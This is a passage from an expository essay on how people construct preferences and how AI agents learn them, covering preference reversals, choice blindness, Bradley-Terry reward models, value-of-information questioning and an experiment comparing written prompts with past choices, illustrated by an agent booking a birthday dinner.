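The researchers interviewed these 11 students and tried to persuade them to change their answers. They told those who held out about a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money. Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript from one student who finally priced a long shot at 550 points and a safer bet at 400, though he had chosen the safer bet over the long shot three times. Given those answers, he should be willing to buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet and sell that for 400, losing 150 points each time he repeated the cycle. Six of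 the 11 students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt.

Economists were skeptical at first. Slovic recounts that in 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed 13 possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to address them, but the reversals remained.

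### Why the answer depends on the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win. They adjust it down for the chance of losing, but not by enough, so they overprice long shots. When people choose between two bets, they have no obvious starting number and pay more attention to the odds.

Later work mostly supports this. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found in 1990 that overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of reversals, and circular choices for only 10%. Also in 1990, Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky replaced some cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, presumably because a dinner is harder to convert into a price.

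A related pattern, the *prominence effect*, matters more for the birthday booking. People give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they adjust a number to make two options equal. In one problem, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. Slovic suggests that the most important attribute gives people a reason for their choice that is easy to defend to themselves and to others.

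Loyalty is such a reason. If the agent asks the woman to choose between her friend's restaurant at $1,800 and the stranger's at $1,200, she might pick her friend's, which implies that the friend and the memory are worth at least $600. If it asks what her friend would have to charge for the two dinners to be equally good, she might say $1,500, which implies $300. She could give both answers in good faith, and which restaurant the agent booked would depend on which question it asked.

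Wording can have a similar effect, known as *framing*, even when the type of answer stays the same. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, had students imagine that they had reserved two beach holidays. One was average in every way, while the other had gorgeous beaches but very cold water. When told to circle the reservation to keep, 64% of students kept the average holiday. When told to circle the one to cancel, 44% kept it.

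In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson propose that people answer questions about their preferences by searching their memories, and that the question sets the order of the search. People look first for an option's good points when asked to choose one, and for its faults when asked to reject one. Whatever comes to mind early makes the rest harder to recall. On this account, the preference is based on real memories, but the question affects which of them influence it.

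Answering a question can also change what a person does later. Weber and Johnson cite research in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a computer raised purchases over the following months by about a third. An agent that asks "Are you thinking of holding the party at your friend's place?" may therefore make that booking more likely.

### When people defend a choice they didn't make

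Experiments on *choice blindness* test whether people notice when someone misrepresents their choice to them. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

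Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Those who missed a swap explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had.

The effect extends to moral and political opinions, which probably matter more to people than strangers' faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of people's answers to moral questions, and 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), the group repeated the trick with policy questions during a Swedish election campaign, and participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers.

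Accepting a false report of their choice can also change what people choose later. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson and colleagues showed participants the same pairs of faces a second time. Participants whose first choice had been swapped were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, and they later rated it as more attractive. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues found shifts in political attitudes that were still present a week later and were larger among people who had given arguments for the altered answer.

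Participants in the 2018 study corrected about half of the altered answers, so these results don't show that people have no real attitudes. But the results do cast doubt on a common safeguard, in which an agent summarises what it has learned and asks the user to confirm it. If the summary wrongly says that the woman cares more about the room than about her friend, she might agree, explain why, and come to believe it. Asking her again without showing her the earlier answer would be a safer check.

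### The case for stable tastes

Plott, whose experiments with Grether had failed to remove the reversals, later proposed that people discover their preferences instead of constructing them. Under his *discovered preference hypothesis* (1996), people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, but with practice, feedback and real incentives, their choices come to reflect stable tastes they already had. The early inconsistencies would then reflect inexperience more than preferences.

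Some evidence favours him. Slovic reports that two teams of economists finally eliminated preference reversals, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But these markets may only have taught people to be consistent, since a person who loses money each time two answers conflict will learn to make them agree, whether or not either was right to begin with. Few of the choices people delegate come with that sort of training.

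Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher, defends stable tastes differently. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), he argues that people have *inherent preferences*, dispositions to like or dislike things that can lie dormant until people encounter those things. Someone could be disposed to love a product that doesn't exist yet. Experiments on preference construction mostly show that the setting can influence a choice between given options, which is compatible with people having lasting tastes that determine what they enjoy. This is hard to dispute in many ordinary cases, since rewording a question won't make someone who hates oysters enjoy them.

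Loomes and Pogrebna found few reversals when they inferred values from people's choices instead of asking for them directly. They offered 101 people two bets, a 30% chance of £40 and a 70% chance of £15. People chose between each bet and sums from £4 to £12, four times for each sum, and the researchers worked out the bet's value from how often people took it. Only 10 of the 101 clearly reversed. When Loomes and Pogrebna asked people to state values, the usual reversals came back strongly.

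So people can be quite coherent within one type of question. An agent that learns only from choices would probably see few contradictions, but it couldn't tell whether asking for prices would have led it to different conclusions about what the person prefers.

Barbara Mellers and her colleagues explain how both sides could be partly right. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found conditions in which people who rated gambles seemed to add their impressions of the odds and the prize, while people who priced them seemed to multiply the same impressions. *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, by Mellers, Weber and colleagues, extended the idea to choosing and rating apartments, where either the weights or the strategy may change while the value of each feature stays constant.

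This is only mildly reassuring about delegated agents. It suggests that the woman's liking for her friend's food, or her dislike of a plain room, may be stable enough to learn. But the agent also has to weigh those preferences against $600, and how she would make that tradeoff changes with the question.

### How preferences settle

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take the middle position that people construct preferences when they are new to something and rely on more settled ones after experience. They studied which kinds of experience make preferences more stable. To make sure that participants began with no relevant experience, they used unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and payment for listening.

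The 84 students began with 20 practice rounds. One group made hard choices, in which a louder noise might be shorter or pay more. Another made easy choices between two identical noises, one of which paid less. Two other groups made no choices; one read descriptions of the noises and the other listened to them. Everyone then made the same 45 choices between new noises and afterward rated them all, so that Hoeffler and Ariely could count how often the choices and the ratings disagreed.

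Disagreements fell significantly over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had practised on hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that this group's preferences had settled sooner. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the groups didn't differ significantly in their total number of disagreements.

The result for confidence is clearer. Students who had practised on easy choices felt significantly surer of their later preferences than those who had practised on hard ones, with no sign that their choices were more consistent. An agent could easily cause the same effect by starting with questions like "Would you rather pay $1,200 or $1,400 for the same dinner?" The woman may then feel that she knows what she wants without having learned anything about how she weighs money against her friend.

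In another of their studies, 39 students made 12 choices from sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all the ovens. Their choices disagreed with the final ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random choices would disagree about 67% of the time, so even the later choices were only loosely related to the ratings.

A preference can also settle without getting closer to a fixed taste. Hoeffler and Ariely point out that many people start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones. Their tastes changed, so even careful questioning before their first beer would not have revealed the later preference.

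### Building a preference on purpose

If every question shapes the answer, one response is to shape it carefully and openly. Gregory and colleagues proposed this for surveys that ask the public how much a clean lake or a wetland is worth. They thought survey designers should work "as architects" who help people build a value they can defend, "not as archaeologists" uncovering one that already exists.

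They build preferences through decision analysis, which gives a different justification for using weights and ranges. Experts provide the facts and the people affected provide the values, so people can say how much they mind dead fish on the beach without understanding fish biology.

Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that their method would also influence people's values, in ways nobody can fully know. Its advantage over asking people to name a single sum is that it leaves a record of what they considered.

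In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) call for a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding known faults in how people construct preferences. They say the code should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. A survey that predicts how people will vote should presumably copy the conditions of the vote, including the distractions, while an agent that helps someone decide has reason to remove those distractions.

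Carlson and Bond tested one simple rule for such a code, which is to let people think about the attributes before they see the options. In the beach holiday study, some students first read about the range of things a holiday might offer, such as very cold or very warm water, without learning anything about the two destinations. This was meant to let them form likes and dislikes before the wording could influence them. It seemed to work, as these students kept the average holiday at similar rates whether they were choosing what to keep (64%) or what to cancel (60%).

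Carlson and Bond also tested preparation on the *decoy effect*, in which an option becomes more popular when a plainly worse version of it is added. Without preparation, 55% of students chose a particular hotel over another, and 79% chose it when the researchers added a similar but worse hotel. Among students who had first read about possible hotel features, 82% chose that hotel without the decoy and 75% chose it with the decoy.

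The decoy no longer helped the hotel, but reading the list seems to have raised the hotel's starting popularity from 55% to 82%, at least as much as the decoy had. Each group had only about 26 students, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, an agent that prepared its user this way could replace one influence on the user's choice with its own.

A last version avoided the problem by having students write down for themselves which features of a hotel's location, pool and services might affect their decision. The hotel's share was 58% without the decoy and 61% with it, close to the 56% among students who had neither written a list nor seen the decoy. This fits the earlier evidence that people should list their own objectives before anyone shows them a checklist. Listing objectives first works only when people know enough to write the list, which is likely for a restaurant but less likely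 for a surgical treatment.

### What an accurate answer would be

When a person has a stable preference, the agent's figure is accurate if it is close to the person's own. When the question helps form the preference, there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Slovic, writing about decision analysis, says that truth "ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome". Some answers can still be better than others, because some processes for reaching them are better. For example, a figure that depends on which restaurant the agent mentioned first is a poor basis for a booking.

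But a good process isn't a sufficient standard, because the woman could answer a careful, balanced set of questions and still dread the evening she has planned. An agent can do better by treating the spread of her answers as information too. Suppose that choosing implies she values the friend and the memory at $600 or more, while adjusting prices implies $300. If her friend offers the dinner for $1,400, only $200 more than the stranger, he is the better choice by either answer, and the agent can book him without working out which is right. At $1,800 the answers conflict, and she needs to decide.

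The agent could then show her both answers and ask what she makes of them. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work on informed consent Slovic discusses, saw the same difficulty for doctors. If patients form their preferences while the doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to create those preferences and must do so consciously, without dominating the patient. The agent should likewise tell her that its questions may have caused the conflict between her answers, and give her time. If she decides that the choice reflected her loyalty and the price was a guess, the agent represents her accurately by acting on that judgment, and a later agent could test whether she still holds it.

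She may also find that she has no view, even after thinking about it. The agent can then book the cheaper dinner, ask her brother, or let her pick on a whim. It shouldn't record the outcome as evidence that she values her friend at less than $600, or use that figure the next time she asks for a table.

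## Learning preferences from choices

An agent can infer a person's utilities from their choices, without asking for weights or dollar values. It can watch what they pick, or show them two dinners and ask which they would rather have. A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 is widely used for this. Developers also use it to train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and much of the recent evidence on learning preferences this way comes from that work.

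### From comparisons to utilities

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a utility *u* and treats every choice as partly random. The probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))).

When two options have equal utility, the probability of choosing either one is 50%. A utility gap of 1 raises the probability of choosing the better option to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 4 to 98%. Under this model, people will therefore contradict themselves now and then, mostly when the options are close in utility.

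Choices reveal only the differences between utilities, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of this way of training language models (RLHF). Adding 100 to every restaurant's utility wouldn't change any predicted choice, so the woman's choices between restaurants can't show whether she would rather have cooked at home. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give an example of a model that scores two answers to one prompt at 101 and 100, and two answers to another at 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but it also scores the worse answer to the first prompt far above the better answer to the second, which nothing in the comparisons supports.

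Choices also leave it unclear how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Researchers often multiply the difference in value between the options by a number for how reliably the person chooses, and comparisons reveal only the product. Someone who mildly prefers her friend's restaurant and chooses carefully can make the same choices as someone who strongly prefers it but often taps the wrong button.

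A *reward model* is a model trained on human comparisons or ratings to score options as people would. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, as in decision analysis, except that the weights come from choices. Training searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose the woman picked her friend's restaurant. Weights that put it 2 ahead gave that choice a probability of 0.88, so they need little correction. Weights that put it 1 behind gave it only 0.27, so training changes them much more. To score text, developers usually take a language model already trained on a large body of writing and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

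### Borrowing from other people's choices

One person makes too few choices to train a large model. Pooling many people's comparisons provides enough data, but the resulting model fits an average taste. If half of diners love loud restaurants and half hate them, the model gives noise a weight near zero and suits neither group.

Personalised reward models learn from other people's data while still allowing for individual differences. In one design, each person's weights are the population's weights plus a personal correction. Training penalises large corrections, so a new user starts with the population's weights and moves away from them only as her own choices accumulate. Designers also reduce how much a model has to learn about each person. A model may describe every option with 4,096 numbers, but if people's tastes are mixtures of eight basic patterns, it needs to learn only eight numbers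 per person.

It is still unclear whether this works for real people. Xu, Wei and colleagues tested it on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 labelled examples per user. A pooled Bradley-Terry model predicted 63% of new choices, and their personalised model predicted 71%. For choices between chatbots' answers, the figures were 80% and 83%. The personalised model also learned from extra unlabelled text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalisation.

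Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, isolated the effect of personal corrections by deleting them after training. They used two collections of people's choices between AI answers, PRISM and Community Alignment. Community Alignment had a median of 225 comparisons per user for 200 users, yet deleting the corrections changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For 60 new users, learning a correction from five choices made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than treating those users as average.

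The method did find individual tastes when they were strong. After the researchers planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data, the method's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that real tastes may be weaker, or take a form that their model can't represent. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a similar test of several other personalised models, which choose among candidate texts. Giving each user another user's fitted parameters changed the chosen text's ROUGE-L score, a measure from 0 to 1 of overlap with a reference text, by at most 0.0008.

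People's tastes in chatbot answers may differ less than their tastes in dinners. Another problem with the birthday booking is that nobody else's data contains this friendship. If the data recorded friendships, a model might learn that people generally pay more at a friend's restaurant, but it still wouldn't learn how much this friend matters to this woman.

### Updating on a single choice

With so little data about her, the agent can do better by tracking several possible descriptions of her and updating the probability of each. Suppose it considers only two. If she is loyal, her friend's restaurant is worth 2 more to her than the stranger's at the current prices. If she is thrifty, it is worth 1 less. The agent starts by treating the two descriptions as equally likely.

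Suppose that $200 is worth one unit to her. The loyal woman values the friend and the memory at $1,000 after allowing for the worse room, which is $400 more than the $600 difference in the bills. The thrifty woman values them at $400, which is $200 less than that difference.

The agent now learns that she once faced the same choice at the same prices and picked her friend's restaurant. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a loyal woman does this with probability 0.88 and a thrifty one with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

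P(loyal | chose friend's) = (0.5 × 0.88)/(0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77.

If she chose the friend's restaurant again, the figure would rise to 0.91. If she had picked the stranger's the first time, it would have fallen to 0.14.

The agent can only consider the descriptions on its list. If she went to her friend's because it was a short walk home, and the list doesn't include that reason, the agent would still grow more confident that she is loyal, because loyalty is the listed description that best fits her choice.

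### When a question is worth asking

The agent can use the same numbers to decide when to ask her instead of guessing. If the stranger's restaurant has a value of 0, then before the agent has seen any choice, booking the friend's restaurant is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average, so that is the better guess. If the agent knew which description was true, it would book the friend's restaurant for a loyal woman and the stranger's for a thrifty one, which is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, or $100.

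After the observed choice, booking the friend's restaurant is worth 0.766 × 2 − 0.234 × 1 = 1.30. Knowing the truth would raise that to 0.766 × 2 = 1.53, so perfect information is now worth about 0.23, or $47. The agent should ask only if she would mind the time, the interruption and any awkwardness about the subject less than losing $47.

Real answers are worth less than perfect information. Suppose she answers the question with the same randomness as she chooses. Before the observed choice, one such answer is worth about 0.25, half the value of knowing the truth. After it, one answer is worth nothing, because even if she said she preferred the stranger's restaurant, the probability that she is loyal would fall only to 0.35, still above the one-third threshold at which the friend's restaurant stops being the better booking. Two answers in favour of the stranger's restaurant would change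 the booking, so an agent that considers only the next question can stop asking too early.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into agents that run on language models. The model lists what the user might want and assigns each possibility a probability. It then simulates possible answers to a question and estimates how much they would improve its decision. If no question would help enough to justify asking it, the agent acts. The researchers tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, choosing flights and online shopping, using two models from 2025.

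The agent did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It also asked more questions when a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, which a simple confidence threshold would not do. But it asked too many questions when the penalty for each was very high. At the highest penalty in one test, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The researchers set these penalties themselves, and they acknowledge that measuring the real burden of questions on a person is an open problem.

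Questions pay better when one answer says something about several preferences. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) offers a simple model in which a user has *n* preferences, the system asks about *k* of them and guesses *B* of the rest wrongly. The user's utility is

U = n − k − B,

so each question costs as much as one wrong guess. A coin flip gets a yes-or-no preference right half the time, so asking about it alone saves at most half a mistake and isn't worth the cost. The question pays only if its answer also improves the other guesses. If the woman says that her friend matters a great deal, for example, the agent can also guess that she will put up with the plain room.

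### Choosing what to ask

An agent that has decided to ask still has to pick a question, and doing this systematically is called *active learning*. An obvious approach is to choose the question whose answer the agent is least able to predict, but the person may not be able to answer it. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. The right speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, so the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A reliable answer would halve the possibilities, but the person can't tell the two speeds apart.

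They trace the problem to *volume removal*, a popular rule that favours questions expected to eliminate the most candidate preferences. They prove that a question with two identical options gets the best possible score under this rule. Their alternative is *information gain*:

information gain = the agent's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty when answering.

A good question is therefore one whose answer the agent can't predict but the person can give easily. The comparison below covers four questions for the birthday dinner, assuming the loyal and thrifty descriptions are equally likely. A bit is the information needed to settle which of two equally likely descriptions is true.

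| Which would you choose? | Chance of the first if loyal | Chance of the first if thrifty | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's at $1,200 or stranger's at $1,200 | 99% | 88% | 0.05 bits |
| Friend's at $1,800 or stranger's at $1,200 | 88% | 27% | 0.30 bits |
| Friend's at $1,900 or stranger's at $1,200 | 82% | 18% | 0.31 bits |
| Friend's at $1,800 or friend's at $1,805 | 51% | 51% | 0 bits |

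At equal prices, both women would probably choose the friend, so the agent would learn little from the answer. The agent can't predict the answer to the last question, but only because the woman would be choosing almost at random.

In experiments by Bıyık and colleagues, people found questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal, and simulated robots learned faster from the information-gain questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested both rules with real users, some of whom worked with a physical robot. Volume removal again produced several questions whose options users couldn't tell apart.

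Information gain doesn't account for how the information will be used. An agent could learn a lot about whether the woman prefers a corner table even when each restaurant has only one table left. The value of asking counts only information that could change the booking.

Neither measure accounts for how a question can shape its answer. Because of the prominence effect, an agent that asks only for choices may become very sure of a loyalty that would have looked weaker if the agent had asked about prices.

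### The same visits, different motives

Suppose the agent also considers habit and a regular discount as explanations for her visits to her friend's restaurant. If loyalty, habit and the discount each imply an 88% chance that she goes there on any given evening, every visit supports all three equally. After a hundred visits, their relative probabilities are the same as at the start.

The explanations lead to different predictions only in circumstances the agent hasn't observed. If the discount ends, a bargain hunter may leave. If the friend sells the restaurant, a customer who came out of loyalty may leave, while one who came out of habit stays. To tell the explanations apart, the agent needs to find such a change in her history or ask her what she would do.

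Economists studying grocery purchases also have difficulty telling whether people keep buying a product because it suits a taste they already had or because they have bought it before. In *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009) examined purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice, and found that some of the tendency to repeat purchases remained after they allowed for differences in taste. This fitted a loyalty created by past purchases, where buyers behave as though a product they have bought before gives them extra utility or, equivalently, as though switching has a psychological cost. It did not fit explanations based on the effort of searching for products or on learning about them.

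*Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* used hurricanes to test more directly whether past purchases affect later ones. When the storms left stores without some brands, buyers had to switch, but they returned to their earlier pattern immediately afterwards, with no clear sign that the forced purchases had changed what they bought later. The usual statistical method did find an effect of past purchases in the same category of goods.

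The estimates also depend on assumptions about purchases made before the records begin. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, by Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, shows that common shortcuts can bias the estimated effect of past purchases by a factor of 2 to 2.5. *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, by Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), makes fewer assumptions and estimates a range for habitual brand loyalty. The range narrows as assumptions are added back. Estimation is harder still for an agent that has only one customer's restaurant bills.

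### Inferring aims from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies the same reasoning to whole courses of action. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that earns the most under a given reward function, which scores actions in each situation. The inverse version takes observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that explains it. An agent might see the woman compare menus, phone her friend and move the party to a Tuesday, and try to infer what she was aiming for.

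To learn a person's preferences from her choices, an agent has to assume something about how well she pursues her aims. Many methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick better options but make random mistakes. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as anchoring, and a method that models only random mistakes will treat the systematic ones as preferences.

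Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can infer without assuming how rational a person is. They describe the person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, π:

p(R) = π.

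They suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help. Many combinations of preferences and planning still fit that behavior. The woman may care about her friend and plan sensibly. She may want nothing and have a planner that produces the same bookings whatever she wants. Or she may want to avoid her friend but plan so badly that she always ends up in his restaurant.

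In general, for any reward function, some planner reproduces the person's behaviour. Whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, the loss under at least one of these reward functions is half the worst possible loss or more.

When several explanations fit the facts, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both the woman's aims and the way she pursues them leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish her real aims from their exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation "she wants to do whatever she does" is simpler than any sensible one, because it doesn't have to describe her biases.

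That last argument is not a proof. Program length also depends on the programming language, so they restrict their claims to languages they consider reasonable. The more basic result, that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's aims, doesn't depend on how simplicity is measured.

People often agree when they infer each other's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they must therefore share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly, which observation alone can't supply. An agent can use such assumptions too. The Bradley-Terry model already assumes that people more often choose what is better for them. This is usually reasonable, but it fails if the woman books her friend's restaurant out of guilt.

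So the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to conclude that she hates her friend. It implies that an assumption the agent's designers made prevents this conclusion, and they could have made a different assumption about guilt.

### Testing the recorded choices

Everything so far assumes that a recorded choice reflects some preference. Two studies tested this assumption on people who judge AI-written text and requests to AI systems.

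Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

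The researchers then gave each rater in the second dataset an inconsistency score. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out.

The 18.6% is hard to interpret because the score measures how much a person's ratings vary across different requests on one theme, such as self-harm, relative to that person's usual variation. It doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same request. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones can therefore look inconsistent, while someone who rates everything on the theme as very harmful looks consistent. This might explain part of the link with strictness.

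Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters. Drawing the panels only from consistent raters, instead of from everyone, flipped the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing them only from inconsistent raters flipped it on 11. The verdicts depend on who is on the panel, but this doesn't show that the consistent raters' verdicts are right. The researchers say that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

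Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the choice blindness experiments with swapped photographs to choices between AI answers. Each of 50 participants chose the better of two answers in 20 rounds. In four of those rounds, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, told them they had selected it and asked why. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

Participants could no longer see both answers, which made the swaps harder to spot. Only 21% of the explanations described the swapped answer, while 35% described the one the participant had actually chosen. Most of the others were too vague to match to either. The experiment shows that people are bad at catching a false record of what they chose. It doesn't show that the choice itself was arbitrary, since each swap came after the choice.

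Wu also tested how false records affect a reward model by reversing some of the labels in a public dataset before training. In a small model, the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong; in a larger model, it halved at about 33%. Accuracy at picking the better answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

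With half of the labels reversed, the comparisons contain no information about which answer is preferred. Using a model trained on them to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random, even though the model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of answers grew.

The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why the estimated gap can be wrong while the agent's predictions stay accurate. Suppose errors reverse one in six records of the loyal woman's choices. She then seems to pick her friend's restaurant 75% of the time instead of 88%, and the estimated gap falls from 2 to 1.1. The agent's best guess is still her friend's restaurant, but it is less sure than it should be and may ask her unnecessary questions.

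Errors do more harm in close decisions. Wu found that reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. This is worrying for an agent because people are probably also least sure what they chose when the decision was close.

### From raters to a person's own life

The people in these studies were judging unfamiliar text they had no personal stake in. Rating a request as harmful is also a judgment about the request, so it is little evidence of what the rater wants. The woman, by contrast, paid for and attended her dinners, and she would surely object if an agent told her that she had held her mother's last birthday somewhere else. Neither the 18.6% nor the 91% is an estimate of how often people's purchases, let alone their friendships, fail to reflect their preferences.

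The reward-model results carry over better because the fitting method is the same whatever the choices are about. The experiments with raters may also apply to quick comparisons in an app, where an agent shows a person one-line descriptions of two restaurants she has never heard of and asks her to tap one.

Defenders of the standard method can reply that it already measures inconsistency. Bradley-Terry is a *random-utility model*, in which the same person's choices vary from one occasion to the next. If someone picks A over B 75% of the time, the model gives A a utility 1.1 higher than B's, a weak preference that an agent can reasonably act on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when choices vary because different real considerations come to mind at different times. They object that the model also assigns a number to someone who has no view, or whose answers depend on the wording or the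 order of the options.

A more detailed model can deal with part of this objection. Suppose the woman picks her friend's restaurant 90% of the time when the question mentions him, and 60% of the time when it gives only the restaurant's name and address. If the agent uses both wordings equally often, it will record 75%, which matches neither situation and would change if it used one wording more often. A model that includes the wording would correctly estimate a gap of 2.2 for the first question and 0.4 for the second. But the agent still wouldn't know which gap to use for the booking, so it would have to ask her.

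## Written instructions compared with past choices

The woman could also tell the agent what she wants in her own words, before it asks anything. A current language model can act on a note like "somewhere warm, not too fancy, and don't go mad on the bill". One sentence can apply to restaurants she has never visited, and she can mention her father's hearing or her friend's money troubles, which no record of past dinners contains. But she has to know what she wants, and the agent has to interpret her words as she meant them.

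She could instead hand over two years of restaurant bills and let the agent work it out.

### An experiment with lotteries

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two approaches on choices between lotteries. American adults, recruited online, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard and six tested for known departures from the standard theory of choice under risk. Each person then wrote a free-form prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. Finally, they themselves chose from 13 new pairs.

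Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each person, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. The choice agent received the 13 earlier choices, and the prompt agent received the written prompt. An agent's *match rate* was the share of the person's 13 new choices that it predicted correctly.

Everyone received $5 for finishing, plus a bonus that gave them a reason to write carefully. A random draw picked one of four sets of decisions about the new pairs: the person's own, the choice agent's, the prompt agent's, or those of whichever agent the person had picked to act for them. A second draw picked one decision from that set, and the person received whatever the lottery chosen in that decision paid out. Ellis and Huang didn't tell people that their own new choices would serve as the test, because people who knew might have chosen to match their prompts.

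Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose prompts contained nothing useful (one read "select A") and 23 who had pasted text into the box, since participants were supposed to write their own prompts. That left 267. An agent in ordinary use would have to serve people like these too, because some users will write almost nothing and others will have a chatbot write their instructions.

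| What the agent knew about the person | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point gap between choices and prompts is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person scored 65%, so the prompt added six points and the choices added nine, which makes the gap look larger. Two choices matched the prompt if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested for departures from standard theory. A conventional economic model that estimated each person's attitude to risk scored 75%, so the language model used the choices about as well as existing methods do.

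The prompts that Claude wrote show that words can convey nearly all of the information in a person's choices, but people mostly didn't find those words. Their prompts averaged 239 characters and relied on "highest" and "chance", while Claude's averaged 1,546 characters and used "expected" and "value" seven times as often. Claude still had to start from the person's choices, so its prompt is more a readable summary of them than an alternative to them. The woman could correct such a summary, which she can't do with a pile of bills, though the choice blindness experiments suggest that she might also approve a wrong one.

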